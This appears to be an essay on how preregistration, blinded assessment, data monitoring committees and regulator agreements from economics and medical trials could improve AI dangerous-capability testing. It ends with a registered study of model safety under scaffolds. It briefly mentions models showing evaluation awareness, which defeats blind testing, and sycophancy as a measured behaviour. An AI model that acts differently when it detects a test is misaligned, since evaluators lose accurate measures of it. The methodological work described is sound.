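Economics shows more clearly why registration might fail. The American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials requires only minimal information. Researchers may attach a pre-analysis plan detailing their hypotheses and how they will test them, but about half do not. For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. For 83 of these articles, the trial was registered before it ended, and 44 of those had a plan.

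The first comparison looked at results close to the threshold for statistical significance. A result is significant at the 5% level when the estimated effect divided by its standard error exceeds 1.96. Without any manipulation, about as many results should fall just above 1.96 as just below it. An excess just above suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance, or that journals rejected results that fell just short. Articles on preregistered studies were about as likely as other articles to have results just above the threshold.

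A second method estimates how much more likely journals are to publish a significant result than a null one. The estimate was 1.65 times for registered trials and 1.67 times for unregistered ones, so registration by itself seems to have had no effect on the preference for significant results.

The picture changed when they divided the registered trials by whether there was a plan:

- With a plan, a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a null one.
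- Without a plan, it was 2.09 times as likely.

Among results close to the 5% significance threshold, the share that was statistically significant was about 10 percentage points lower in articles with a plan. There was no such difference at the looser 10% threshold. Brodeur and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they added it after suggestions from other researchers, and it compares 44 articles with 39. The result does make sense, though, because a registration that names a trial and its general aim rules out very little. Similarly, an AI company that announces it will test a model for biological risks commits itself to very little unless it also says which questions it will ask, how many attempts the model gets, and what score would worry it.

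### Registered results that never appear

Comparisons of published papers leave out preregistered studies that were never published. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) listed the hypotheses in registrations from the economics registry and looked for the results eight to nine years later. They found no results for 58% of the hypotheses.

Of the hypotheses with available results, 64% had produced null results, so economists were evidently able to publish them. This casts doubt on the usual explanation that results are missing because researchers hide null ones. The team then ran an experiment on the researchers. Some received an email encouraging them to report their missing results, with an empty form. Others received a form that the team had filled in as far as it could, and a third group was also offered $1,500 or 30 hours of a research assistant's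 time.

The email with the empty form had no effect on how many results became available. The filled-in form raised the share by about six percentage points, and offering money or help did not raise it further. The newly reported results were null about as often as those already available, whereas one would expect more nulls among them if researchers had been suppressing many null results. The researchers who explained their missing results gave mostly mundane reasons. For about half of the hypotheses, the trial had failed or never happened, or nobody had collected the data. For another fifth, the researchers still intended to do the analysis. Researchers who were hiding results may have been slower to answer.

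A missing result is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than it looks, at least among academic economists, though a company with a product to sell has a stronger motive to conceal. Even so, outsiders could ask about the missing 58% only because the registry listed what the researchers had planned.

### Drug trials in the regulator's files and in the journals

Medicine, unlike psychology and economics, has a nearly complete record to compare the journals with. A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must give the agency the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, whatever they showed.

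In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA files to study 12 antidepressants. The FDA had records of 74 trials, and the results of 23 had never been published. Only about half of the 74 trials had found a significant benefit (Ioannidis, 2008, *Effectiveness of antidepressants*), but nearly all of the published reports claimed one. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that each drug's apparent benefit was between 10% and 41% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals.

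In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals faithfully reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% of those for the older drugs). They exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs.

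Vilazodone is an example of the effect the remaining bias can have. The company ran seven trials that met the researchers' criteria, two positive and five negative. Only the positive ones appeared in journals, so a doctor who read every published trial would have seen no negative results.

Turner and colleagues' list of the 30 newer trials suggests that registration contributed to the improvement. It gives a public registry number for 22 trials, all of which were published in a journal. Only two of the eight trials without a number were published, and the unpublished six included the five negative vilazodone trials. But the unnumbered trials may have been run before registration became standard in 2005, when companies were also freer to leave failed trials unpublished. Newer trials were also about three times as large as older ones, which made them harder to hide.

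Registration can make a study hard to hide, but it doesn't ensure that the published account is accurate. Two registered trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, had negative results but were published in a journal as significant successes.

### The fall in positive heart trials

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 on, 2 of 25 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, and all of the later ones were.

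Registration required researchers to name their primary outcome, the one result by which they would judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin therefore checked the other outcomes in the later trials. In 12 of the 25, another heart-related measure had improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome at the end, they might have reported success in nearly half of the trials, and the success rates in the two periods would have been much closer.

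Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, which would make a benefit harder to find, but placebos were about equally common in both periods. Publication bias is an unlikely cause because almost all trials of this size get published. They conceded that ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute had also become much more involved in running the trials.

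A shift to outcomes that are harder to improve doesn't explain the fall either. Many of the early trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of people who die. But among the listed trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, roughly 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000, compared with 1 of 21 afterwards.

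Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Their sample switched from unregistered to registered trials at a single date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be the cause.

A more recent comparison avoids this problem because its trials were all published in the same period. According to *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) had favourable results, against 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). The timing of registration seemed to matter less. Favourable results were somewhat more common in trials registered late or not at all (76%) than in those registered before the main outcome was first measured (64%), but this difference was not significant by the paper's standard. By the 2010s, research teams that had never registered were probably unusual in other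 ways too.

### Plans that researchers do not follow

Registering a primary outcome works only if the paper reports it. Outcome switching means replacing the registered outcome with another, usually after seeing the data. The COMPare project checked trials in leading medical journals against their registered outcomes and found papers that had dropped some of them or added new ones without disclosing the change.

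Some psychology studies also depart from their preregistered plans without saying so. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, according to *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, a PLOS Blogs account of a workshop at the Royal Society in London. Only three had either followed their plan fully or disclosed every departure from it. Fourteen reported analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of these disclosed this. Five left out some of the planned analyses.

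Not all of these departures are a problem. Some were tiny, and a researcher who discovers a mistake in the plan ought to change it, but readers need to be told about any departure.

Researchers can analyze recordings of the brain's electrical activity in a particularly large number of defensible ways, which makes studies of it a fair comparison for experiments on language models. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson and colleagues surveyed such studies and found 385 preregistrations and registered reports, 92 of which had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 had fully kept to their plans. On average, the papers matched about 60% of the registered details. Clayson thinks busy researchers fail to report small changes that they expect to make no difference, and he does not suspect fraud.

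Departures from the registered plan may partly explain why plain preregistration shows so little effect on results. Registered reports plausibly have an advantage because stage 2 reviewers check for such departures. An AI company could arrange the same check cheaply by giving one outside reviewer the dated test plan and the final report and asking for a list of differences.

### Other explanations for the gap

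Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and the choice may depend on what they expect to find. Guaranteed publication is most valuable to someone testing a hypothesis that is unlikely to be supported. Anne Scheel pointed out at the Royal Society workshop that many of the most prestigious journals do not offer registered reports, so a researcher who expects a spectacular result may do better to wait for it and then submit to one of those journals. Registered reports would then test more doubtful hypotheses than other papers and have a lower success rate, even if nobody in either group was biased.

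This probably explains some of the gap, but it would have to be a very strong effect to explain all of it. Take O'Mahony's averages of 78% and 46%, and suppose that both kinds of paper report honest tests with 80% power. The share of true hypotheses would be

- ordinary papers: (0.78 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 97%
- registered reports: (0.46 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 55%

If researchers' hypotheses were right 97% of the time, running the experiments would add little information. With the lower statistical power common in psychology, more than 100% of hypotheses would have to be right, which is impossible. The calculation is rough because O'Mahony also counted partly supported hypotheses, but the choice of hypotheses seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

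Replications only partly explain the low success rate of registered reports. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, often because someone doubts the original results, and replications fail more often than new studies. But when Scheel and colleagues excluded replications, the success rate of registered reports rose only from 44% to 50%.

The coders could also have been biased. O'Mahony's coders knew which kind of paper they were reading, and so did those of Scheel and colleagues. Hiding this would have meant removing much of the text, especially from the registered reports. O'Mahony also did not preregister the analysis, because the coding rules had to change during the work. A coder who expected negative results from registered reports might have read ambiguous conclusions as negative, though coders would have had to misread many papers to produce a gap of 32 percentage points.

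The harder problem is that researchers who volunteer to have their plans reviewed may be more scrupulous than average, and might have reported their null results honestly in any format. The calculation above cannot rule this out, since it shows only that the ordinary literature is distorted. This matters a great deal for AI safety because the companies whose tests most need checking are the least likely to volunteer, so the useful question is what happens when review is mandatory.

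Medical registration is the best evidence on that because it became compulsory. Self-selection can't easily explain the fall in positive heart trials, although other changes around 2000 might. Other evidence on compulsory registration is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, which found that the number of results close to the significance threshold did not change after medical journals began to require registration. They also cite Oostrom's finding that registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour the sponsor's product. The situation Oostrom studied is closer to that of an AI company testing its own model.

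Drug companies hope for positive results, and advance commitment seems to produce more null results. AI developers testing for dangerous abilities, by contrast, usually hope for null results, so if commitment works the same way, it should produce more reports that a model can do something dangerous. If a regulator required advance commitment and then saw more of these reports, the increase might not mean that models had become more dangerous.

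Requiring plans would not necessarily produce good ones, either. Brodeur and colleagues found that plans were associated with more credible results among economists who chose to write them, but warn that this association might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. Someone who has to file a plan but wants to keep every option open can file a vague one.

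## What studies of medical trials show about blinding

A registered plan specifies which outcome will count, but someone still has to judge whether each patient's wound has healed or depression has lifted. In many trials, that person knows who received the new treatment. Medical researchers have tried for decades to measure how much this knowledge distorts results, but their findings disagree surprisingly often, given how well established blinding is.

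### Measuring what blinding does

Most of this research uses odds ratios. Suppose 20 of 100 wounds fail to heal under a new dressing and 40 of 100 under the old one. The odds of failure are 20/80 = 0.25 and 40/60 = 0.67, so the odds ratio is 0.375, and a lower number means a better dressing. Now suppose an assessor who knows which dressing each patient had is generous to five patients in the new group and counts 15 failures instead of 20. The odds ratio falls to 0.265. Dividing the unblinded figure by the blinded one gives the ratio of odds ratios:

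0.265 / 0.375 = 0.71

Researchers would say that the unblinded assessor exaggerated the odds ratio by 29%. A ratio of 1 would mean that blinding made no difference.

The easiest way to estimate this ratio is to compare many blinded trials of a treatment with the rest. Kenneth Schulz and colleagues did this in 1995 and found that trials that were not double blind exaggerated odds ratios by 17%. The exaggeration was 41% in trials that failed to conceal the allocation, so that the staff enrolling patients could find out which group the next patient would join.

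Those two findings are hard to separate because careful researchers tend to take both precautions. Trials described as double blind may also be larger and better run in other ways, as Hróbjartsson points out in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*. Blinding may therefore not be the reason if these trials show smaller benefits.

A better method is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same outcome in the same patients. The treatment, hospital and allocation are then identical, which rules out most other explanations for a difference between their judgments. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may not be typical.

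### Two assessors, the same patients

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. Most tested surgery or another procedure, and most outcomes required judgement, such as the severity of a patient's angina. In a trial of wrinkle fillers, for example, an unblinded clinician inspected the patients' faces, while three blinded evaluators looked at photographs.

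The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 57%. A larger, similar review later pooled 43 trials and found an exaggeration of 29%.

The raw counts show how this happened:

| Treatment failures counted by | New treatment | Control |
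|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessors | 649 | 686 |
| Unblinded assessors | 421 | 563 |

The unblinded assessors were too optimistic about everyone, but much more so about patients who had received the new treatment. If the two groups were about the same size, blinded assessors saw 5% fewer failures with the new treatment and unblinded assessors saw 25% fewer. (Adding up counts from different trials is crude, so these percentages are only a rough guide.)

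The bias came from a small share of patients. In the typical trial, changing the assessments of 3% of patients would have removed it. In one multiple sclerosis trial, changing the assessments of two of the 140 patients would have been enough. Assessors in the typical trial agreed on 78% of patients, but ordinary disagreement does little harm if it favours neither group.

Checking AI graders by measuring how often they agree can miss a bias large enough to change the result. Suppose two graders each read 100 transcripts from an old model and 100 from a new one. The blinded grader finds 20 dangerous successes in each set. The other grader knows which model is new, is biased toward finding it safer, and dismisses six of the new model's 20 successes as too vague to be useful. The graders still agree on 194 of the 200 transcripts, or 97%, which most people would consider excellent. But by the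 second grader's count, the new model's odds of a dangerous success are 35% lower than the old model's, when there is actually no difference.

The 36% is an average across trials whose individual ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. In one trial, which compared a new pill for an eye infection with the older intravenous form of the same drug, the unblinded assessors strongly favoured the intravenous form. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average as a correction factor, because an outsider cannot tell which way a particular assessor is biased. In every trial, the blinded and unblinded assessments also differed in some way besides blinding, as when one assessor might see a patient's face and the other a photograph of it, but these differences did not clearly affect the result.

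The team also blinded its own raters, as this research recommends. Before colleagues rated how subjective each outcome was, other team members blanked out every table, graph and passage in the trial reports that compared the two kinds of assessor. They recorded no accidental unmasking.

### The large study that found nothing

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, returned to the comparison between trials on a much larger scale. Their project, MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, each containing both blinded and unblinded trials. They worked out which groups of people were blinded in each trial, sometimes by writing to the researchers, whereas earlier studies had relied on the vague label "double blind". They then analysed the effect of blinding each group separately.

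| Who was not blinded | Who judged the outcome | Ratio of odds ratios (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The patients themselves | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Healthcare staff | Staff, through decisions such as readmission | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Healthcare staff | Blinded observers or patients | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
| Assessors | The assessors, on subjective outcomes | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

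None of these differs clearly from 1. Moustgaard and colleagues had not expected this and offered three possible explanations: blinding matters less than people think, comparisons between trials are unreliable, or the estimates were too imprecise to show the effect. They recommended that researchers continue to blind trials in the meantime.

Imprecision explains much of the conflict. For assessor blinding, MetaBLIND's interval includes exaggerations of up to 14%, and the 2012 study's interval includes exaggerations as small as 4%. An average exaggeration of about 10% would fit both studies, and a bias of that size can determine whether a modest benefit looks real.

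The two studies also covered different kinds of trials. The 2012 trials mostly involved surgery and procedures, where the unblinded assessor may believe in the operation, whereas about half of the meta-analyses behind MetaBLIND's assessor figure were of drugs. MetaBLIND could also include only topics in which some trials were blinded and others were not. When researchers think blinding is essential for a topic, they all use it, so MetaBLIND may have excluded the topics where blinding matters most.

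Confounding could have hidden a real effect of blinding in MetaBLIND, but only if it made unblinded trials find smaller benefits. If unblinded trials are also sloppier, they should exaggerate benefits more, and MetaBLIND should have overestimated the effect. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest one way confounding could hide an effect. Trials that imitate ordinary practice, with varied patients who don't always take their pills, are less likely to use blinding and also tend to find smaller benefits, which could offset any exaggeration from the lack of blinding.

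Michiel Tack later criticised the MetaBLIND figure for patients who reported their own outcomes. Of the 132 trials behind it, 68 had tested how well people remembered information, which is a poor basis for conclusions about pain or mood. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, either the blinded or the unblinded side had no more than two trials. Moustgaard and Hróbjartsson (2023) replied that these were standard problems in interpreting such studies and did not change their conclusion. But the figure is fragile, since it moved from 0.91 to 1.10, crossing 1, when they left out trials with unclear blinding in the original paper. Tack's criticism does not affect the finding about assessors, which rests on 397 trials.

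Reviews that combine this work agree that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits but disagree about how much. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found a 14% exaggeration when they pooled comparisons within trials, and called the influence of blinding modest. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, found a 31% exaggeration for subjective outcomes and rated the evidence as high certainty. The comparisons within trials are the better evidence that the bias exists, but MetaBLIND is a good reason not to assume that every unblinded trial is wrong by a third.

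### Outcomes that need judgement

One would expect unblinded assessors to introduce more bias when an outcome takes more judgement to assess, and most of the evidence points that way. Recording a death correctly, for example, doesn't require blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that studies mixing objective and subjective outcomes found practically no effect of blinding assessors (a ratio of 1.01), but comparisons restricted to subjective outcomes found that unblinded assessors clearly exaggerated treatment effects. This held for yes-or-no outcomes, scores on a scale, and the time until an event.

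Among subjective outcomes, it is less clear that exaggeration increases with subjectivity. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found an exaggeration of 45% for clearly subjective outcomes and 7% for moderately subjective ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In MetaBLIND, the most subjective outcomes showed, if anything, slightly less exaggeration than the others. It is therefore fairly safe to say that recording a death doesn't require a blinded assessor, but much less safe to rank judgements by how much they need one.

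Cancer trials are a middle case because doctors judge tumours from scans but usually follow written rules for measuring them. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* describes earlier comparisons between local investigators and central reviewers. One found that local investigators overestimated how many tumours responded to treatment by 17.5%, and two found no overestimation. Detailed scoring rules may limit how much investigators' hopes affect their assessments, though these studies can't establish that.

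AI tests also range from objective to subjective. Knowing which model produced a multiple-choice answer or an exploit makes little difference to the score, because the answer either matches the key or doesn't, and the exploit either gets into the target computer or fails. But someone has to judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would really help a novice, or whether an evasive answer counts as a refusal. A human grader should make those judgements without knowing which model wrote the answer or what result the company wants. A model used as a grader should be blinded in the same way, since its prompt may contain the name of the system under test. Removing the name is easy, although human and model graders may still recognise a familiar style.

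Panels might also reduce bias. Only one of the 21 trials in the 2012 review had unblinded assessors reach their verdicts by consensus, and that trial showed no bias. One trial is weak evidence, but AI developers could easily test the idea.

An AI company testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, so trial results on side effects are a closer comparison than results on benefits. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials that did not blind participants than in blinded trials (ratio 0.68, interval 0.53 to 0.88). MetaBLIND found a similar ratio of 0.64 for harms in trials that were not double blind, though the interval just included 1.

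This direction is a little surprising, because patients who know they are taking a new drug might be expected to blame it for unrelated symptoms such as headaches, which would push the figure up. Perhaps doctors who know the treatment ask fewer questions about harms or explain them away more readily. Both findings come from comparisons between trials, which have the weaknesses described above, and the 0.68 is based on only 82 trials. Still, they are a reason not to assume that unblinded testers will err on the side of caution.

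### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Wang and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether blinding the people who analyse the data makes a difference in medicine. Particle physicists often blind their analyses, and Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman reviewed their methods in 2005. In the simplest, the hidden offset, a computer adds a secret number to the quantity being measured, so a team whose data give 4.08 might see 4.31. The team can still look for errors by comparing parts of the data, because the offset shifts every part equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. But they can't tell whether a correction moves the result towards the value they expect, so they can't use a match with that value as a reason to stop looking. When they agree that the analysis is finished, they freeze it, remove the offset and publish the result. Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter argued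 in *Nature* in 2015 that biologists, psychologists and social scientists should adopt such methods too. An AI laboratory could add a hidden offset to a model's average score while its staff decide which faulty questions to drop. It would also have to hide the individual answers, because anyone who saw them could work out the true average.

### A committee that sees what the trial team cannot

Blinding creates an ethical problem in a long trial. If the new drug is killing people, someone has to notice before the trial ends. Medicine's solution is the data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who see the results as they accumulate while the trial team stays blinded.

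The sponsor appoints the committee before the trial starts, and together they write a charter that says when the committee will meet, what it will see and what would justify stopping. During the trial, a statistician who is independent of the trial team prepares a report that compares the groups. The meeting usually has an open part, where the sponsor and investigators discuss matters such as recruitment using figures that combine all the groups. The sponsor and investigators then leave, and the committee reviews the comparison in private before recommending that the trial continue, change or stop. If it recommends continuing, the trial team learns nothing else, so it can't tell whether the drug is slightly ahead or slightly behind.

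The stopping rule has to allow for repeated looks at the data. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing a single test at the usual threshold, but a committee that applied this threshold at each of five equally spaced looks would wrongly declare success about 14% of the time. (This is lower than the 23% calculated earlier for five independent tests because each look includes all the earlier data.) In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a popular rule that requires very strong evidence at the first look and less at each later one. With five looks, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 to stop the trial at the first look, but only below about 0.04 to declare success at the last. This keeps the overall chance of a false success at 5%.

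The committee treats such a rule as a guide, because no formula can anticipate every situation. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the 1980s tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Many doctors already prescribed these drugs and expected them to save lives. In 1989 the trial stopped using two of them, encainide and flecainide, after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Investigators who believed in the drugs and saw the early deaths might well have attributed them to other causes.

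Some committees have tried to stay blind by reading results under code letters. The FDA advises against this in its guidance because a committee should want much stronger evidence before stopping a trial for benefit than for harm, and it can't apply different standards if it doesn't know which group took the drug. The people responsible for safety see the unblinded results, and their independence and the rules written beforehand protect against bias.

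The same division would suit a long series of tests on an AI model during training. A small outside group could see the running scores for dangerous abilities, with authority to recommend a halt, while the staff who write and grade the tests do not see them. But keeping scores from the people who run the tests is harder than keeping trial results from doctors at scattered hospitals.

### Agreeing the design with the regulator

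A company can spend several years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a trial and then have the regulator object to its design. The FDA's special protocol assessment reduces this risk, and it is the closest arrangement in medicine to outcome-blind review by a government body.

Before the trial begins, the company sends the FDA its full protocol with specific questions, for example about which patients to enrol, what to measure, or how to analyse the results. The agency aims to answer within 45 days. If it objects, the company can revise the protocol and resubmit it, or go ahead without an agreement. If it accepts, it confirms in writing that the design is adequate to support an application for approval, but it does not promise to approve the drug.

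US law limits when the FDA can go back on such an agreement. The FDA and the company can change it by written agreement. Otherwise, the FDA can withdraw only if the director of the reviewing division finds that a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since the trial began. The company also loses the protection if it departs from the protocol or gave the FDA false information.

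The FDA agreed to a trial of a drug that Amarin derives from fish oil. The trial measured triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, on the assumption that lowering them would prevent heart attacks. The drug did lower them, but by then other drugs that lower triglycerides had failed to prevent heart attacks and strokes in large trials. The assumption looked doubtful, so the FDA withdrew its agreement in 2013. In 2018 another Amarin trial, which counted heart attacks and strokes, found that the drug reduced them. Condemning the 2013 decision because of this later result would be outcome bias, since the FDA could not have known it at the time.

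An agreement about an AI test would need a similar exception, because new ways of getting a model to show its abilities appear constantly, and a test that was reasonable in March may be far too weak by June. The FDA's rule is useful because it requires a new *scientific* problem. A company would have no grounds for changing the test just because it disliked its score, and neither would a regulator that found a low score hard to believe but couldn't say what was wrong.

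### When blinding fails

All this assumes that the people who are supposed to be blind really are. Some treatments have such obvious effects that people in a trial described as double blind can still tell who received the treatment.

Patients' knowledge of their treatment seems to matter a great deal when they report their own symptoms. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part of the trial. In trials of complementary medicine, the unblinded patients' reports exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, more than many effective treatments achieve. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* adds that control patients are more likely to drop out of unblinded trials, which can distort the comparison further.

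The more recent figure from Wang and colleagues looks even more dramatic. They give a ratio of odds ratios of 0.36 for unblinded patients who report their own outcomes. But the standard conversion from standard deviations to odds ratios turns 0.56 into exactly that number:

e^(−0.56 × 1.81) = 0.36

It therefore seems to be the same result from the same small set of trials, and not independent confirmation.

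The best-known recent failure of blinding occurred in Lykos Therapeutics' trials of MDMA (ecstasy) with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. The control group received the same therapy with an inert placebo. In the second of the two main trials, which had 104 participants, about 94% of those who took MDMA and 75% of those on placebo guessed correctly which they had taken.

The company had foreseen the problem and had independent raters, who did not know what anyone had taken, interview the participants by video and score their symptoms. But blinding raters does little good when they can only score what participants tell them, and most of these participants knew what they had taken. Someone who has waited years for this treatment and then feels nothing after swallowing the capsule may well describe their symptoms more gloomily.

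Symptoms improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more with MDMA. If participants' knowledge of their treatment had inflated this difference by as much as it did in the complementary medicine trials, only about 0.14 would be left. Nobody knows whether it did, and the two kinds of treatment are very different, but the calculation shows why a large, statistically significant effect did not settle whether MDMA worked.

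The FDA had agreed to the trial design, including the inert placebo, in a 2017 special protocol assessment. A low dose of MDMA would have made it harder for participants to tell which treatment they had received, but in earlier trials low doses had seemed to do worse than an inert placebo, so comparing the full dose with a low dose would have made the full dose look more effective. In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment was effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. In August the FDA declined to approve it and asked for another trial. Failed blinding was a major concern, but there were others. The trials had not properly recorded effects such as euphoria, which bear on the drug's potential for abuse, and reviewers also questioned how long the benefit lasted.

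The company had followed a design the regulator accepted, so it is easy to sympathise with. But the regulator's acceptance did not guarantee that the blinding would work, and everyone involved had reason to suspect it would not. They could have decided beforehand how many correct guesses would count as failed blinding and what extra evidence the company would then need.

Blinding can also fail in AI testing, when a model shows evaluation awareness or a grader can tell which model wrote an answer. A test plan could require graders to guess which model wrote each answer, and include a response for when they guess too well. Graders should guess before they see any scores. Patients who recover tend to assume they had the real drug, and a grader who has just read an impressive answer may similarly assume it came from the newer model.

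## Preregistered and blinded experiments on AI models

Researchers have some freedom to choose outcomes and analyses after the fact in a drug trial, but they have far more freedom in an experiment on a language model because they can also change the setup and run it again. A researcher who dislikes a result can reword the question, adjust the setting that controls how random the model's replies are, or switch to another model, and have new data within minutes.

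### Thousands of versions of one experiment

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom in such experiments. Some are easy to overlook, such as how much text the model may produce before it must answer, which tools it has, and what happens when it refuses.

The way refusals are counted can change a result considerably. Suppose the model in the pathogen test described earlier gets 24 of the 200 questions right, gets 96 wrong and refuses the other 80. Its score is 12% if refusals count as failures and 20% (24/120) if they are left out. The lower score is closer to what an ordinary user would get and the higher one is probably closer to what the model knows, so a company could defend either after seeing both.

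Vaccaro used anchoring to show how quickly these choices multiply. People who see an arbitrary number before estimating something tend to give an answer closer to that number, and researchers have asked whether language models do the same. The simulation varied six things:

9 models × 3 system prompts × 3 anchor distances × 3 ways of presenting the anchor × 5 questions × 2 rules for outliers = 2,430 versions

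Vaccaro scored each version on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores ranged from below 0, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report that all three show human-like anchoring, and appear to have done a careful robustness check.

The simulation does not settle whether models anchor, and Vaccaro doesn't claim that it does. Part of the spread is less worrying than it looks, because anchoring may really depend on the question and on how far away the anchor is, and a psychologist would normally average over several questions instead of reporting one. But a reader who sees only the published version can't tell where its result falls in the range.

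### What a plan has to fix

Vaccaro addresses this with a preregistration template that has fields for these choices. Researchers give the model's exact version and the date they used it, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. They include every prompt word for word and state the sampling settings, output limits, and rules for retries and refusals. If another model will grade the answers, they also fix that model's version and its grading prompt. Anyone planning to check a finding on several models must name them all beforehand and report every result.

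Researchers who fill in the template also report how many prompts they tried in pilot tests, which models they used, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. If they tried 15 prompts before choosing one, readers should know about the other 14, although trying that many is not misconduct.

Plans can include decisions that depend on early results. In Vaccaro's example, researchers commit to adding 500 tokens (units of text) of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and to using harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer who hopes for a low score would welcome a switch to harder questions whenever the model does well, so the plan should require the developer to publish the score on the original questions too.

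### A registered study of six models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the fullest example of these methods in AI safety. Developers usually run safety benchmarks on a bare model, which receives a question and returns an answer. But customers often use the same model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools or splits up its work. Gringras examined whether the bare model's safety scores still hold when it runs inside a scaffold.

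The study compared direct use with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer each one, and a final call combines the answers. The study tested six leading models of February 2026 in all four arrangements, on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, appropriate refusal, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). After exclusions, 60,112 scored evaluations remained.

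Most of the scoring needed no blinding because a program compared the chosen option with the answer key. For the refusal benchmark, which supplied 19% of the evaluations, another model judged the answers. Gringras's software first removed traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model being tested.

With 60,000 evaluations, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Gringras therefore registered in advance that a change would count as practically zero if its whole 90% confidence interval lay within an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in either direction. ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.2, so the effect was statistically significant but within the margin. The multi-agent result was almost the same. Without the registered margin, an author could have decided after seeing the results whether to call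 either one a significant loss of safety or no meaningful change.

Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%. This drop of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) was far outside the margin.

A margin for the average of six models can still mislead, because companies deploy individual models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better. When Gringras applied the margin to each scaffold on each benchmark, only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed. A company that registers a margin should set it for the specific model it intends to release and the intended use of that model.

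### The format of the question and the rule for scoring it

Much of the map-reduce drop came from how the scaffold passed on the questions. Three of the benchmarks were multiple choice, and when map-reduce split up a question, most of the calls that worked on the parts did not include the answer options. Gringras tried a version that put the options back, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested but none for Llama 4.

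This led to another experiment, in which five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (answers that resist the user's view) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias (unbiased answers) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
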